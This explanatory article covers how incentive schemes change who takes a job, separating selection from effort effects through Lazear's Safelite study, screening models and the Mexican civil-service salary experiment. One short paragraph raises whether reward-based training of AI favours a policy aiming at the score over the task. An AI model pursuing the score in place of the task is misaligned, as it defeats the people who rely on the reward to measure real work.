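# How incentive schemes select which kinds of agents take a job

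## Two effects of a pay scheme: who applies and how hard they work

An incentive scheme is the set of rewards that an employer attaches to a job, such as the wage, bonuses for results and the prospect of promotion. Economists have mostly tested whether such schemes get more work out of people who already hold the job. A scheme also affects who wants the job, which matters a good deal in nursing, teaching and other public work, where results depend partly on whether staff care about the people they serve. Many policymakers worry that generous rewards will attract the wrong people. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the frequent argument that governments should keep rewards low so that only those who care about the service apply. Since about 2010, economists have tested this argument in field experiments during real recruitment drives.

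Suppose a home-care agency for elderly people switches from paying its assistants by the hour to paying them by the visit. Some assistants will fit more visits into a day. This is the effort effect, the change in performance that comes from the same people behaving differently under the scheme. Over the following months, the staff will change too. Quick workers, who earned no more than anyone else under the hourly wage, will now find the job worth taking, and some of those who prefer to work slowly will leave. This is the selection effect, the change in performance that comes from different people taking the job.

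Whether someone applies depends on her outside option, the best alternative she would give up by taking the job. The same rise in pay can attract a supermarket cashier but not a trained nurse, who would give up a much higher wage. The agency then hires only some of the applicant pool, so a change in the pool may not show up among the staff. Hiring can undo the change or make it worse, depending on the interviewer's skill.

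### Why a plain comparison fails

Suppose one agency pays by the visit and its assistants average ten and a half visits a day, while a neighbouring agency pays by the hour and its assistants average eight. The second agency might gain less than two and a half visits per assistant by copying the first, because the first may employ faster people. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) gives another example. Hedge fund managers earn more than commercial bankers and take more of their income as performance pay (pay that depends on measured results). Putting the bankers on the same terms might raise their productivity only a little, since most of the people who thrive on those terms have already gone to hedge funds.

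The problem has an exact form. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, considers workers who choose between an hourly wage and a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per unit of output. Write Y₁ for what a person would produce on the hourly wage, Y₀ for what the same person would produce on the piece rate, and D = 1 for those who choose the hourly wage (D = 0 for the others). With E for the average, the observed gap between the two groups is

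E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0]).

The term before the plus sign is the effort effect among those who chose the hourly wage. The bracket is the selection effect, which is how much the two groups' average output would have differed if everyone had worked on the piece rate. Nobody can calculate either effect from the gap alone, even with more data of the same kind, because both contain E[Y₀ | D=1], the average output that hourly workers would have had on the piece rate. That output is unobserved because they never worked on the piece rate.

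A further complication is that employers choose pay systems to suit their circumstances. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects* uses payroll records from a tree-planting firm in British Columbia to compare the same planters under both systems, which controls for differences between people. Its model also has to account for how the firm chose between the systems. If a firm paid fixed wages on stony ground and piece rates on soft soil, for example, the planters would plant more trees on piece rates even if they worked no harder.

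### Safelite: following the same workers

The best-known attempt to separate the two effects is Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), which used data on 3,707 car windscreen installers at Safelite Glass, an American firm, over 19 months in 1994 and 1995. Until January 1994 the firm paid them by the hour. New managers then moved them in stages to a piece rate that averaged $20 per unit of glass, with a guarantee of roughly $11 an hour for any installer whose weekly piece earnings fell below that. Safelite's computers already recorded how much glass each installer fitted, so Lazear could compare most individuals' output under both systems.

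The installers averaged 2.69 units per eight-hour day under hourly pay and 3.23 under piece rates, a rise of 20 percent. This figure is not adjusted for the season, storms (which break glass) or whatever else the new managers changed over the period. When Lazear controlled for month and year, the gap grew to 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. He reads this as 36 percent, but it equals a rise of about 43 percent, and the published version of the study gives 44 percent.

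He then gave each installer a separate baseline, so that the estimate used only changes in the same person's output. The estimate fell to 0.20 on the logarithmic scale, or about 22 percent. This effort effect is five ninths of the total on that scale, and the rest is usually attributed to selection. Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021), a retrospective on his work, gives the common summary that output rose by over 40 percent, about half from effort and half from better workers.

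The effort half of the gain is better supported than the selection half. Bruce Shearer's tree-planting experiment, which Lazear and Shaw cite, found a similar gain of around 20 percent when planters moved from a fixed wage to piece rates. The selection half is the remainder after subtracting the effort effect, so it may include other effects. Lazear points out that the total would overstate the effect of piece rates if Safelite had switched its best installers first. The firm started with its lower-wage areas, and it's hard to say whether that raises or lowers the remainder.

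Departures give more direct evidence that the workforce changed. Lazear found that the switch raised the monthly departure rate by about 0.7 percentage points, a fifth of the usual rate, but made productive installers more likely to stay relative to unproductive ones. One would expect this, because a fast installer on an hourly wage earned the same as a slow one and could often do better elsewhere, and the piece rate removed that reason to leave. Slow installers still had the guarantee, though Lazear suspects that some of them expected harder times, or that the firm had become less patient with them.

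Sick leave is the clearest example of selection in the study. Average hours of paid sick leave fell by almost 60 percent after the switch to piece rates, but the hours each worker took barely fell. The firm lost installers who took a lot of sick leave and hired people who took little. Anyone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that piece rates made individual workers take less sick leave.

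The evidence on new recruits is weaker. On piece rates, workers who joined after the switch averaged 3.00 units a day, against 3.17 for those who joined before it. Lazear argues that the newcomers were still better workers for their level of experience, because output rises steeply with time in the job. He may well be right, but his argument depends on an adjustment for experience that, as he acknowledges, partly reflects the departure of weak installers.

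### Two experimental designs

An experimenter can do better than a leftover, by arranging for different people to take the job for reasons that have nothing to do with how the job will treat them. One way is to vary what applicants hear and then give every recruit the same terms:

1. Divide the places where the employer is recruiting into two groups at random.
2. Advertise the job with different rewards in each group, and keep the rest of the advertisement the same.
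3. Let people apply, and hire by the same procedure everywhere.
4. Once people have accepted, put all of them on identical terms and tell them so.
5. Compare how the two sets of recruits perform.

Since everyone now works under the same incentives, any difference in performance should come from the people themselves. Ashraf and colleagues used this design in Zambia, where some recruitment posters for a health job emphasized career prospects and others emphasized service to the community.

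Step 4 is the weak point because it surprises some recruits. A person who answered a modest advertisement may work harder out of gratitude when she learns of the better terms, and the comparison then understates how much the better advertisement achieved through selection. It overstates this if she dislikes what she learns, perhaps because she wanted to get away from career ladders. Experimenters can look for signs of these reactions, such as recruits dropping out soon after they learn the terms, but can't design the experiment to rule them out.

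Herbst ran a version of this experiment online, with 3,030 people and a five-minute typing task that paid 3 cents per correct sentence. Everyone outside a control group could choose an hourly wage instead, which he set at random between $1.20 and $21. After people chose but before they started typing, he raised the wage to $21 for a random half of those who had accepted less. Some people who had accepted very low wages were then working for the same pay as people who would accept only high ones, so any difference in their output reflected who accepts which wage. Herbst estimated that a 10 percent higher wage offer drew in a marginal worker whose output was higher by about 1.6 percent of the average. To measure the effect on effort, he compared whole groups that had received different offers, including the people who declined, and scaled the difference in output by the share who accepted.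 Hourly pay lowered output by about 6.4 percent of the average. Both effects appeared even in a five-minute task, but these sizes probably don't apply to long-term jobs.

The other design randomizes twice, once at recruitment and again after hiring. The experimenter advertises one pay scheme in some places and another elsewhere, as before. When the recruits have started, a fresh draw decides which scheme each of them (or each workplace) will actually work under, whatever the advertisement promised. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, did this with teachers in Rwanda. The result is four groups. For the home-care agency they might look like this, with invented figures for visits per day:

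| | Works on hourly pay | Works on pay per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for hourly pay | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Applied for pay per visit | 8.5 | 10.5 |

Differences along a row are effort effects, since the same kind of recruit works under two schemes, and differences down a column are selection effects. The total gain from changing the scheme outright is two and a half visits, the difference between the top left and bottom right cells.

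In this example, the people whom pay per visit attracts also respond to it most, so the selection effect is half a visit in one column and a whole visit in the other. Selection therefore accounts for either a fifth or two fifths of the total gain, and both figures are correct. A statement like "half of it was selection" is always ambiguous in this way, including in Safelite's case. The design with a single randomization yields only one column, because all its recruits end up on the same terms. Randomizing twice yields both, but it gives some recruits an unwelcome surprise, and it works only if applicants don't expect the second draw, since otherwise they would no longer be choosing between the advertised schemes.

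### Losing motivated people and demotivating them

Policymakers worry that rewards could damage prosocial motivation, which is how much a person values the benefit their work brings to others. This could happen in two ways, which people often confuse.

Suppose the agency introduces pay per visit and, a year later, its clients complain that nobody stops to talk any more. The same assistants may have changed. They used to stay for tea because they liked the clients, but now that they are paid per visit, they think of each visit as a transaction. Economists call this motivation crowding-out, and it belongs to the effort effect. Alternatively, the assistants who stayed for tea may have left, or people like them may have stopped applying, without any individual changing. This is a selection effect, which Ashraf and colleagues describe as the counterpart of crowding-out at the point where people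 decide whether to take the job.

Clients make the same complaint in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the scheme has soured people who once cared, more careful hiring won't help, because the agency had already hired well. If the wrong people are applying, an interview that tests for kindness might solve the problem without a change to the pay scheme. Whether it does depends on how the pool of applicants has changed. Suppose twenty devoted people used to apply and now thirty indifferent people apply as well. The average applicant is less devoted, but the agency can still choose from all twenty. If ten of the twenty had stopped applying, even a perfect interview could find only the ten who remained.

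The Safelite data settle little of this. They show that output rose, and Lazear writes that they unambiguously refute the claim that money incentives may reduce output. But they come from one firm, where a computer counted every windscreen and an installer whose work failed could have to redo it without pay. They don't measure whether the installers liked their work or cared about the drivers, and in home care much of what matters goes uncounted. Lazear and Shaw themselves expect people who value internal motivation over outside rewards to move towards salaried jobs, which is the same worry the policymakers express more strongly. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to measure applicants' motivation before the job can change it.

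A related question arises for AI systems trained with a reward, a score used to strengthen or weaken a model's behaviour. Training produces a policy, the learned rule by which the model chooses its actions or outputs. A policy that aims at the task can earn the same reward as one that aims at the score, so the question is which of the two training tends to favour.

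## When higher pay drives away motivated applicants, and when it does not

Someone who believes in a job will often take it for less than she could earn elsewhere. The argument for low pay in public and charitable jobs starts from this observation, which goes back to Adam Smith. If devoted people will accept a low wage and indifferent people won't, an employer who can't tell them apart at interview can screen out the indifferent ones by paying little.

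### Low pay as a filter

A charity wants managers who would rather feed more people than have a nicer office. In *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations: Getting More by Paying Less?* (1998), Handy and Katz argued that such people may select themselves if the charity offers lower money wages. Four years earlier, according to *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of how directors of Canadian nonprofits see their pay, Eckel and Steinberg had pictured managers who care about income, perks and the public good in different proportions.

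In *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2002), applicants differ in ability and motivation, and a charity can test for ability but not motivation. If it commits to a low wage, it can be certain that anyone who applies is motivated. It has to commit, presumably because indifferent people would have a reason to apply if the charity might raise its offer for a promising candidate.

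In Delfgaauw and Dur's 2007 model, motivated workers work harder and accept less money for a given amount of effort. A higher posted wage makes the employer more likely to fill the vacancy, but it also attracts less motivated applicants, so average motivation falls. The best wage is therefore low, but usually not the lowest that anyone would accept. Only the most motivated person in the economy would accept that wage. She may never see the advertisement, and people who are nearly as good would not apply. Handy and Katz avoid this problem by assuming that their charity has an infinitely large pool of potential applicants that includes every type of person.

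They also leave out the time and effort of applying. Someone who has spent two days on forms and interviews can't get those days back. An employer who is free to set the wage afterwards could offer just enough for her to accept, and if she foresees this, she won't apply. Delfgaauw and Dur show that the employer needs to promise to pay at least some amount, and that the filter then depends on how low this minimum is. Promising a maximum doesn't help.

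Their argument is only about selection. They set aside motivation crowding-out, and in their model rewarding even highly motivated workers for effort still makes sense.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) lists Francois (2000), on motivation and government provision, and Prendergast (2007), on bureaucrats, alongside these papers as having a similar result. This grouping is rather loose, at least for Francois. According to Delfgaauw and Dur, he assumes that the employer can see how motivated a worker is, and such an employer doesn't need a filter to find motivated applicants.

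Delfgaauw and Dur say the same of an early version of Besley and Ghatak's 2005 work on organizations with a mission. Ashraf and colleagues cite that work for the idea that a job's mission can itself select and motivate staff. A hospice, for example, attracts people who care about the dying, perhaps at any wage. On this view, motivation depends on the match between person and job. Delfgaauw and Dur similarly remark that a motivated vet is unlikely to make a motivated butcher.

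It is also unclear how much charities filter applicants through low pay in practice. *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (2020) uses tax data on workers who change employers, and reports that the average nonprofit worker earns 5.5 percent less than the average worker in a for-profit firm. It attributes 80 percent of this gap to differences between the workers, since those in nonprofits would earn less in either sector. Only the remaining fifth, about 1 percent of earnings, comes from nonprofits paying the same person less. Few people who are indifferent to a charity's mission would turn down a job over 1 percent. But the penalty is much larger in classic charities, which Handy and Katz's argument fits best, than in nonprofits that resemble businesses.

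### Adding talent to the model

In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, what a person could earn elsewhere has nothing to do with how good she is. Low pay can leave a post empty, but it never costs the employer talent. Dal Bó and colleagues drop this assumption. Each person in their model has a market quality v, which is what she expects to earn elsewhere, and a public service motivation p, which is the extra value she gets from holding a public job. Both are in the same units as the wage w. In its simplest form, the rule is that she applies if

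w + p ≥ v.

The full model has two stages. Applying costs an amount c. By the time an offer arrives, her outside option has moved by some random amount e, which averages zero, and she takes whichever job is then better. Compared with the v she expected, the public job is worth w + p − v and the alternative is worth e. If an offer is certain, she should apply when

E[max(w + p − v, e)] ≥ c,

where E is again the average. Pay, motivation and market quality enter this condition only through w + p − v, so a straight line, v = w + p − k, divides those who apply from those who don't. The constant k depends on the cost of applying and on how uncertain outside earnings are. If applying is cheap, k is negative, and some people apply for a job that they would turn down today, as insurance. Setting k to zero gives the simple rule. In either version, raising pay by one peso moves the line by one peso.

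Dal Bó and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes what a higher wage then does to the applicant pool:

- The pool grows and its average quality rises.
- If motivation and quality are independent in the population, the pool's average motivation falls.
- If quality rises with motivation, and does so faster than one for one, the pool's average motivation rises.

### Fifteen possible applicants

Suppose fifteen people could work for a home-care agency, one for each combination of an outside option v of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and a motivation p of 0, 2 or 4, so motivation is independent of the outside option. Each person applies if the wage w plus p is at least v.

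| Pay | Applicants | Mean outside option | Mean motivation | Ablest applicants (v, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.67 | 3.33 | (4, 4) |
| 4 | 9 | 4.22 | 2.44 | (8, 4) |
| 6 | 12 | 5.17 | 2.33 | (10, 4) |
| 8 | 14 | 5.71 | 2.14 | (10, 2) and (10, 4) |

Unpaid volunteers are the most devoted group in the table, and every rise in pay lowers the applicants' average devotion, as advocates of low pay claim. But the agency has only three volunteers to choose from, and the best of them could earn no more than 4 elsewhere.

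When pay rises from 4 to 6, three people join the pool. One could earn 6 elsewhere and doesn't care about the work, one could earn 8 and cares somewhat, and one could earn 10 and cares a great deal. Their average motivation is 2, which lowers the pool's average from 2.44 to 2.33. None of the original nine leaves, because higher pay doesn't drive anyone away in this model.

The claim that higher pay lowers average motivation needs a qualification. In their 2012 working paper, Dal Bó and colleagues base their proof on the fact that higher pay lowers the motivation a person of given quality needs before she applies. This doesn't quite settle what happens to the average, because pay also changes the mix of qualities in the pool. Suppose the people in the example could earn only 2 or 10 elsewhere. At a pay of 4, the three who could earn 2 apply, and their average motivation is 2. At 6, the person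 who could earn 10 and has a motivation of 4 joins them, and the average rises to 2.5, although motivation and outside option are still independent. Few labour markets have such a large gap in outside options, and the average does fall for the smooth distributions that economists usually assume, such as the normal. Still, the effect on the average is an empirical question even when motivation and talent are unrelated.

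### When devoted people have better alternatives

Now suppose that more devoted people could also earn more elsewhere. Take five people with motivation 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let each one's outside option be twice her motivation, so v = 2p. The rule w + p ≥ v then becomes p ≤ w. At a pay of 1, only the people with motivation 0 and 1 apply, and their average motivation is 0.5. At a pay of 3, everyone up to motivation 3 applies, and the average is 1.5. Low pay still filters applicants, but it removes the people the employer most wants, because everyone who stays out is both abler and more devoted than everyone who applies.

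Here, each extra unit of motivation makes the agency's job worth one unit more to a person, but it also comes with outside earnings that are two units higher, so more motivated people are less likely to apply. This is why Proposition 1 requires quality to rise faster than one for one with motivation.

The intermediate case, where the two effects cancel, is probably common. Delfgaauw and Dur acknowledge that if other employers offered jobs with the same intrinsic rewards, a worker's outside option would depend on her motivation, and their case for low pay would be weaker. For example, if a nurse would care equally about the dying at either of two hospices, her devotion won't affect which one she chooses. A hospice that cuts its pay below the other's will lose devoted and indifferent nurses alike. Low pay therefore works best at selecting motivated workers when no other local employer has the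 same mission.

The conclusions change again if quality rises less than one for one with motivation. Suppose v = 3 + p/2, with p running from 0 to 4 as before. At pay of 2, only people with motivation of at least 2 apply, and their average motivation is 3 and average outside option 4.5. At pay of 3, everyone applies, and the averages fall to 2 and 4. Higher pay has made the pool worse in both respects, the outcome that advocates of low pay fear most. Dal Bó and colleagues rule this out by assuming the steeper relation. When motivation and quality go together, their result that higher pay always improves quality depends on that assumption.

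Whether the steeper relation is realistic depends partly on how much pay people would give up to do work they care about. If the most devoted applicant would give up only 200 pesos a month more than the least devoted, the condition holds as long as she can earn slightly over 200 pesos a month more than the least devoted applicant elsewhere. That seems quite likely if employers in general value the traits that make someone public-spirited. If devoted people would give up half their income, the condition is very hard to meet. Dal Bó and colleagues write that the case of positive correlation is "not meant to generate general insights", and they use it mainly to explain why a higher salary in Mexico drew applicants who were both more able and more inclined to public service.

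### Hiring from the top or at random

How higher pay changes the motivation of the people hired also depends on how the employer chooses among applicants. In the fifteen-person example, the ablest applicant at a pay of 4 could earn 8 elsewhere and has a motivation of 4. At a pay of 6, the ablest could earn 10 and also has a motivation of 4. An agency that hires the ablest applicant therefore gets someone more able and equally motivated by offering the higher wage. The same holds if it hires the three ablest applicants, whose average motivation is 3.33 at either wage. An agency that hires at random can expect motivation to fall from 2.44 to 2.33.

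Ashraf and colleagues prove a more general version of this in the theory behind their recruitment experiment in Zambia. Each person in their model has an ability a and a prosociality s between 0 and 1, which measures how far she feels the community's gain as her own. The two are independent in the population. The job gives her material benefits M, meaning the wages she can expect over her career, whether or not she performs well. An advertisement that stresses career prospects raises the M that she expects. They derive two results:

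1. Higher material benefits attract abler people who would not otherwise have applied. The least able applicant may become less able than before, in which case the pool grows, or more able, in which case its size may go either way.
2. Whatever the benefits are, the most able applicant is also the most prosocial. Raising the benefits leaves the prosociality of the applicant at this upper margin unchanged, and it may raise or lower the average.

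The people in the top row of the worked example behave this way. Someone with excellent alternatives applies only if she cares a great deal about the work. Self-selection alone creates this link between talent and devotion among applicants, since the two are unrelated in the population. This is one reason Ashraf and colleagues chose to assume independence.

Their result about the average is weaker than Proposition 1. At any given level of ability, better prospects attract less prosocial people. But they also attract unusually prosocial people of such high ability that none of them would have applied before. Either group may have the larger effect on the average, as in the example with the gap in the middle.

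Both results require ability to be worth more to a worker outside the job than in it. Ashraf and colleagues give a numerical version in which a health worker with ability a gets ξs² + as + M from the job and κa² + a elsewhere, where ξ and κ are positive constants and s is the value she places on each unit of health she produces. One more unit of ability is worth s to her in the job, and s is never more than 1. Outside the job, the same unit is worth more than 1. The assumption suits rural Zambia, where health workers' pay didn't depend on results and the usual alternative was farming or small trade, in which people keep whatever extra they produce.

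Hiring the ablest applicants no longer protects against a loss of motivation if the job rewards talent as much as the market does. Suppose the home-care agency pays each of the fifteen people 2 less than she could earn elsewhere. Everyone with a motivation of at least 2 applies, whatever her ability, and the two ablest applicants have an average motivation of 3. If the agency then raises everyone's pay by 2, all fifteen apply, and the three ablest have an average motivation of only 2. If motivation matters for the work, a scheme that ties pay closely to ability could therefore do more damage than an equally generous flat wage.

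Very high flat pay also weakens the protection. In the table, pay of 8 attracts someone who could earn 10 and cares only moderately. The ablest applicants are then no longer all highly devoted, because the agency has already reached the most talented people in town and can expand only by attracting less motivated ones. The argument for hiring from the top works best when the job still pays too little for most of the ablest people, which is probably true of a community health post but may not be of a central bank.

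An employer who could hire for motivation directly would not need the filter. In Delfgaauw and Dur's analysis, an employer who can observe motivation hires the most motivated applicant and has to weigh only the wage bill against the risk of an empty post, while one who can't observe it faces the dilution described above. If applicants can credibly prove their motivation, promising a decent minimum wage gives them a reason to do so, and the harm to selection disappears. Work trials and personality tests might serve as proof, although Delfgaauw and Dur note that applicants choose how to behave in them.

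In the fifteen-person example, the agency gets four highly motivated applicants when pay is 4 and five when pay is 6. If it can identify them, higher pay gives it more of them to choose from. The case for low pay is therefore strongest when an employer can judge neither ability nor motivation, and weaker when an interviewer can judge either one reasonably well, at least while pay is flat and moderate.

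### When candidates expect different chances

Dal Bó and colleagues stress that Proposition 1 depends on the assumption that every applicant has the same chance of an offer. If candidates believe that their chances depend on their type, the weakest and the strongest may apply, but not those in between. A weak candidate might apply because the job would be so much better than what she has, and a strong one because she is confident of an offer. Someone in the middle may decide that neither reason makes applying worthwhile. Higher pay could then bring in the middle group, and its effect on average quality would depend on how many people were at each end.

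Competition can also discourage people from applying. When better pay attracts stronger candidates, everyone else's chances of being hired fall, though they fall least for the most able. Suppose that applying to the home-care agency costs a day's wages. At a pay of 6, the three people who could earn only 2 elsewhere don't apply because their chances are too low. The pool then has nine members, the same number as at a pay of 4, so counting applications would not reveal that higher pay had attracted anyone. The mean outside option has risen from 4.22 to 6.22, while mean motivation is still 2.44.

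Ashraf and colleagues include these unequal chances in their model, which is why the pool can grow or shrink in their first result. They also find that among weak candidates, the more prosocial ones are more willing to apply despite poor odds, because they have more to gain if they succeed. If the most devoted of the three non-applicants applies after all, the agency has ten applicants with an average motivation of 2.6. In that case, higher pay has raised average motivation by discouraging people who were neither able nor devoted.

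If all three stay at home, however, one of them is a highly motivated person who would have applied at the lower wage. Higher pay drives her away, which is the effect most critics have in mind. She doesn't apply because she expects to lose to someone better qualified. The loss is small for an agency that hires on ability, but serious for one that would have chosen her for her motivation.

All these models also assume that people know what the job is like and learn nothing about it from the wage. But a devoted person might infer from a generous wage that the work is more commercial than she had hoped, and she might then stay away even if she was sure of being hired. Dal Bó and colleagues set such inferences aside, and an experiment in Uganda later examined them.

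## Mexico: a higher salary for civil servants

In the summer of 2011, Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents to work in 167 of the country's most marginalized municipalities, where income per head was about half that of other municipalities and drug cartels were a serious worry. Agents would find out which public services a community lacked and report them to the federal government, which would then try to provide them. The contracts were temporary, though agents could expect renewal for as long as the programme lasted. Because senior officials were willing to set the salary by lottery, Dal Bó and colleagues could use the recruitment drive to test their Proposition 1, under which higher pay could either raise or lower applicants' average motivation.

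### One job at two salaries

The programme sent advertisements to 113 schools in 106 localities, mostly places with a small community college, to attract young, educated people. The lottery assigned a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) to 65 of these localities and 3,750 pesos to the other 41. The advertisement described the job and gave a telephone number and an email address. Operators asked callers where they had seen the advertisement, then told them the salary for that locality and the date of a screening exam there. They answered questions about the job from a script.

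Every school in a locality offered the same salary, and callers had to take the exam at the school where they had seen the advertisement. If people had known about both salaries, they might all have gone to the better-paid sites, even for a difference of a few pesos, and the experiment would have greatly exaggerated how much pay matters. The safeguards were imperfect, since 37 percent of the people who turned up had never registered, and some of them had heard about the exam from others. But only 76 of the unregistered candidates knew of more than one site.

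The high-salary and low-salary localities were similar on 14 of the 15 characteristics that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. The exception was the indigenous share of the population, which was 16 percent in the high-salary localities and 27.5 percent in the low-salary ones. Adjusting for this difference didn't change the results.

In total, 2,254 people took the three-hour exam. Their average age was 27, and only 14 percent had a job at the time. The programme ruled out the 379 who did worst on an intelligence test. It sorted the rest into four groups by salary and test score, then made offers for each vacancy to people drawn at random from the matching group. Some municipalities also required candidates to speak the local indigenous language. Motivation played no part in these choices, so the average motivation of the applicant pool mattered more than it would for an employer who hired the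 top applicants.

### What the exam measured

The intelligence test was a short form of Raven's matrices. Each of its 12 puzzles shows a pattern of abstract figures with a piece missing, and the candidate picks the piece that completes it. The test requires no particular schooling, but the short form can't usually distinguish between people in the top 5 percent. Dal Bó and colleagues also measured quality by each candidate's earnings in her latest job. Earnings reflect skills that the puzzles don't measure, and they are close to the model's outside option, though they also depend on luck.

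A 44-item questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Another questionnaire, by the American public administration scholar James Perry, measured public service motivation. Candidates rated how far they agreed with 40 statements, such as "Politics is a dirty word", on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements were grouped into six modules: attraction to policy making, commitment to policy making, compassion, self-sacrifice, civic duty and social justice. Dal Bó and colleagues rescaled the scores for each module so that applicants at the low-salary sites had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged the six scores to get an index.

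Fonseca, Nascimento and Dias explain in *Preliminary Study of Adaptation of the Motivation Model* that the 40 statements are the form Perry initially proposed. Most later research uses or adapts his shorter version, which has 24 statements and four dimensions. Earlier studies had found that its compassion statements were unreliable and that its statements about policy making didn't obviously measure attraction to public service. To fix these faults, Kim, Vandenabeele and colleagues tested new statements on 2,868 local civil servants in 12 countries. They concluded in *Investigating the Structure and Meaning of Public Service Motivation across Populations* that the questions probably mean somewhat different things in different languages and cultures. That makes it risky to compare Mexican scores with Korean ones, but it matters less in this experiment, which compares Mexicans with other Mexicans.

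In the exam, candidates also answered questions about volunteering, charity work and voting, and played three games with imaginary money. In the first, the candidate decided how much of 50 pesos to give to an anonymous stranger. In the second, she decided how much of 50 pesos to put into a joint account, which would grow by 40 percent before she and a partner divided it equally. In the third, someone with 50 pesos offered her one peso, and she could accept or reject the offer.

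### Abler applicants, with no sign of lower motivation

The table shows the main differences between applicants at the two kinds of site, after adjustment for region.

| | Low-salary sites | Difference at high-salary sites | Standard error | q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous monthly wage (pesos) | 3,480 | +819 | 175 | 0.00 |
| Has work experience | 45.9% | +16.7 points | 4.8 | 0.00 |
| Currently employed | 10.4% | +5.3 points | 1.9 | 0.02 |
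| Raven score (out of 12) | 8.49 | +0.51 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness (1 to 5) | 4.24 | +0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism (1 to 5) | 2.25 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Personality index | 0 | +0.087 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Public service motivation index | 0 | +0.092 | 0.046 | 0.09 |
| Belief in social justice (1 to 5) | 3.65 | +0.075 | 0.026 | 0.04 |
| Compassion (1 to 5) | 3.00 | +0.066 | 0.031 | 0.14 |
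| Did charity work in the past year | 60.5% | −9.6 points | 4.1 | 0.05 |
| Gift to a stranger (of 50 pesos) | 23.5 | +0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Dal Bó and colleagues tested 32 characteristics, so one or two would probably look significant at the 5 percent level even if the salary affected none of them. The q-value corrects for this. If a reader accepts every result with a q-value of 0.05 or less, about 5 percent of those results should be false positives.

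The higher salary attracted people with better alternatives. Their previous wages were more than a fifth higher, and the number of applicants per site who had earned over 5,500 pesos a month roughly doubled, from 2.9 to 5.9. Applicants at the high-salary sites also solved half a puzzle more on average (0.19 standard deviations), and those sites had fewer candidates with below-average scores. Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that weaker candidates expected tougher competition and didn't apply, a discouragement effect that their basic model leaves out. Years of schooling didn't differ, perhaps because the advertisements had gone to places with colleges.

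All the results about ability and past work in the table remain significant at the 5 percent level after the correction, as do conscientiousness and neuroticism. The two indices are significant only at the 10 percent level. Of the six modules in Perry's questionnaire, only social justice remains significant, and it isn't one of the four dimensions in his shorter version. Dal Bó and colleagues also tested each difference by simulating 1,000 random assignments of the salaries to sites and counting how many produced a difference at least as large. For the motivation index, 5 percent did. But they counted only differences in the same direction, and counting both directions would give roughly 10 percent.

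J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports a rise in motivation of 0.09 standard deviations. This is the average rise across the six rescaled modules. An average of six scores varies less from person to person than a single score does, and the index has a standard deviation of only 0.72 among the applicants. Relative to the index's own standard deviation, the rise is about 0.13 standard deviations, which is still small. Sites with the higher salary also drew more people from the upper part of the motivation scale, so an employer seeking the most motivated candidates would have had more of them to choose from, if their answers were honest.

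The answers about behaviour were more mixed. Applicants at high-salary sites were less likely to have done charity work, a difference that is only just significant after the correction. They may have cared less about others, or people with jobs may have less time, though these applicants were no less likely to have volunteered. They were also more likely to reject the offer of one peso out of 50 (58 percent against 51 percent), which Dal Bó and colleagues interpret as a willingness to pay to punish meanness. Pride could equally explain the rejections, which cost the applicants nothing in this game.

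### Filling the posts

Pay also affected how many people the programme could hire. The high-salary sites had about 26 percent more applicants, an extra 4.7 people on a base of 18, but the standard error was 4.4, so the difference could easily be chance. The effect on acceptance of job offers is clearer. At 3,750 pesos, 42.9 percent of those offered a job took it. At 5,000 pesos, the share was 15.1 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 5.4.

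Most of that gain came from the programme reaching more people by phone. Operators rang candidates three or four weeks after the exam and kept trying for about a week. The higher salary cut the share they couldn't reach by 13.5 points, but it cut refusals by only 1.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presumably, some of the people who didn't answer had found other work or lost interest. Those who refused 3,750 pesos got another call a few days later offering 5,000, and some accepted. Dal Bó and colleagues leave these second offers out of their estimates.

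From these figures, they calculate the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which the number of recruits rises for each 1 percent rise in pay. A salary a third higher brought 26.3 percent more applicants, and each selected applicant was 35.2 percent more likely to take the job. Together, these increases give 71 percent more recruits (1.263 × 1.352 = 1.71), and dividing 71 by 33 gives an elasticity of about 2.15. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity would be infinite, because an employer who paid slightly more than its rivals could hire as many people as it liked. The estimate depends heavily on the rise in applications, which is uncertain. If the true rise was zero, the elasticity is only about 1.07.

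The programme also assigned candidates to municipalities at random, so Dal Bó and colleagues could see how the effect of pay varied with the difficulty of the posting. Among the people the operators reached, about 80 percent accepted a post less than 100 kilometres from home at either salary. For posts more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance stayed at around 80 percent at the higher salary but fell to 25 percent at the lower one. Any public spirit the low-salary applicants had was not enough to persuade most of them to move that far. The pattern was similar for poor municipalities and for violent ones, though the estimates for violent ones were less precise.

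### How much the motivation scores can prove

Dal Bó and colleagues summarize their result as "no evidence of adverse selection effects on motivation". This is weaker than evidence that there were no such effects, since a small or noisy study could miss them. For the scores, though, the experiment comes fairly close to supporting the stronger claim. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the index runs from just above zero to 0.18. The rise itself is doubtful, but even allowing for the less favourable reshuffling test, a fall of more than a few hundredths is unlikely.

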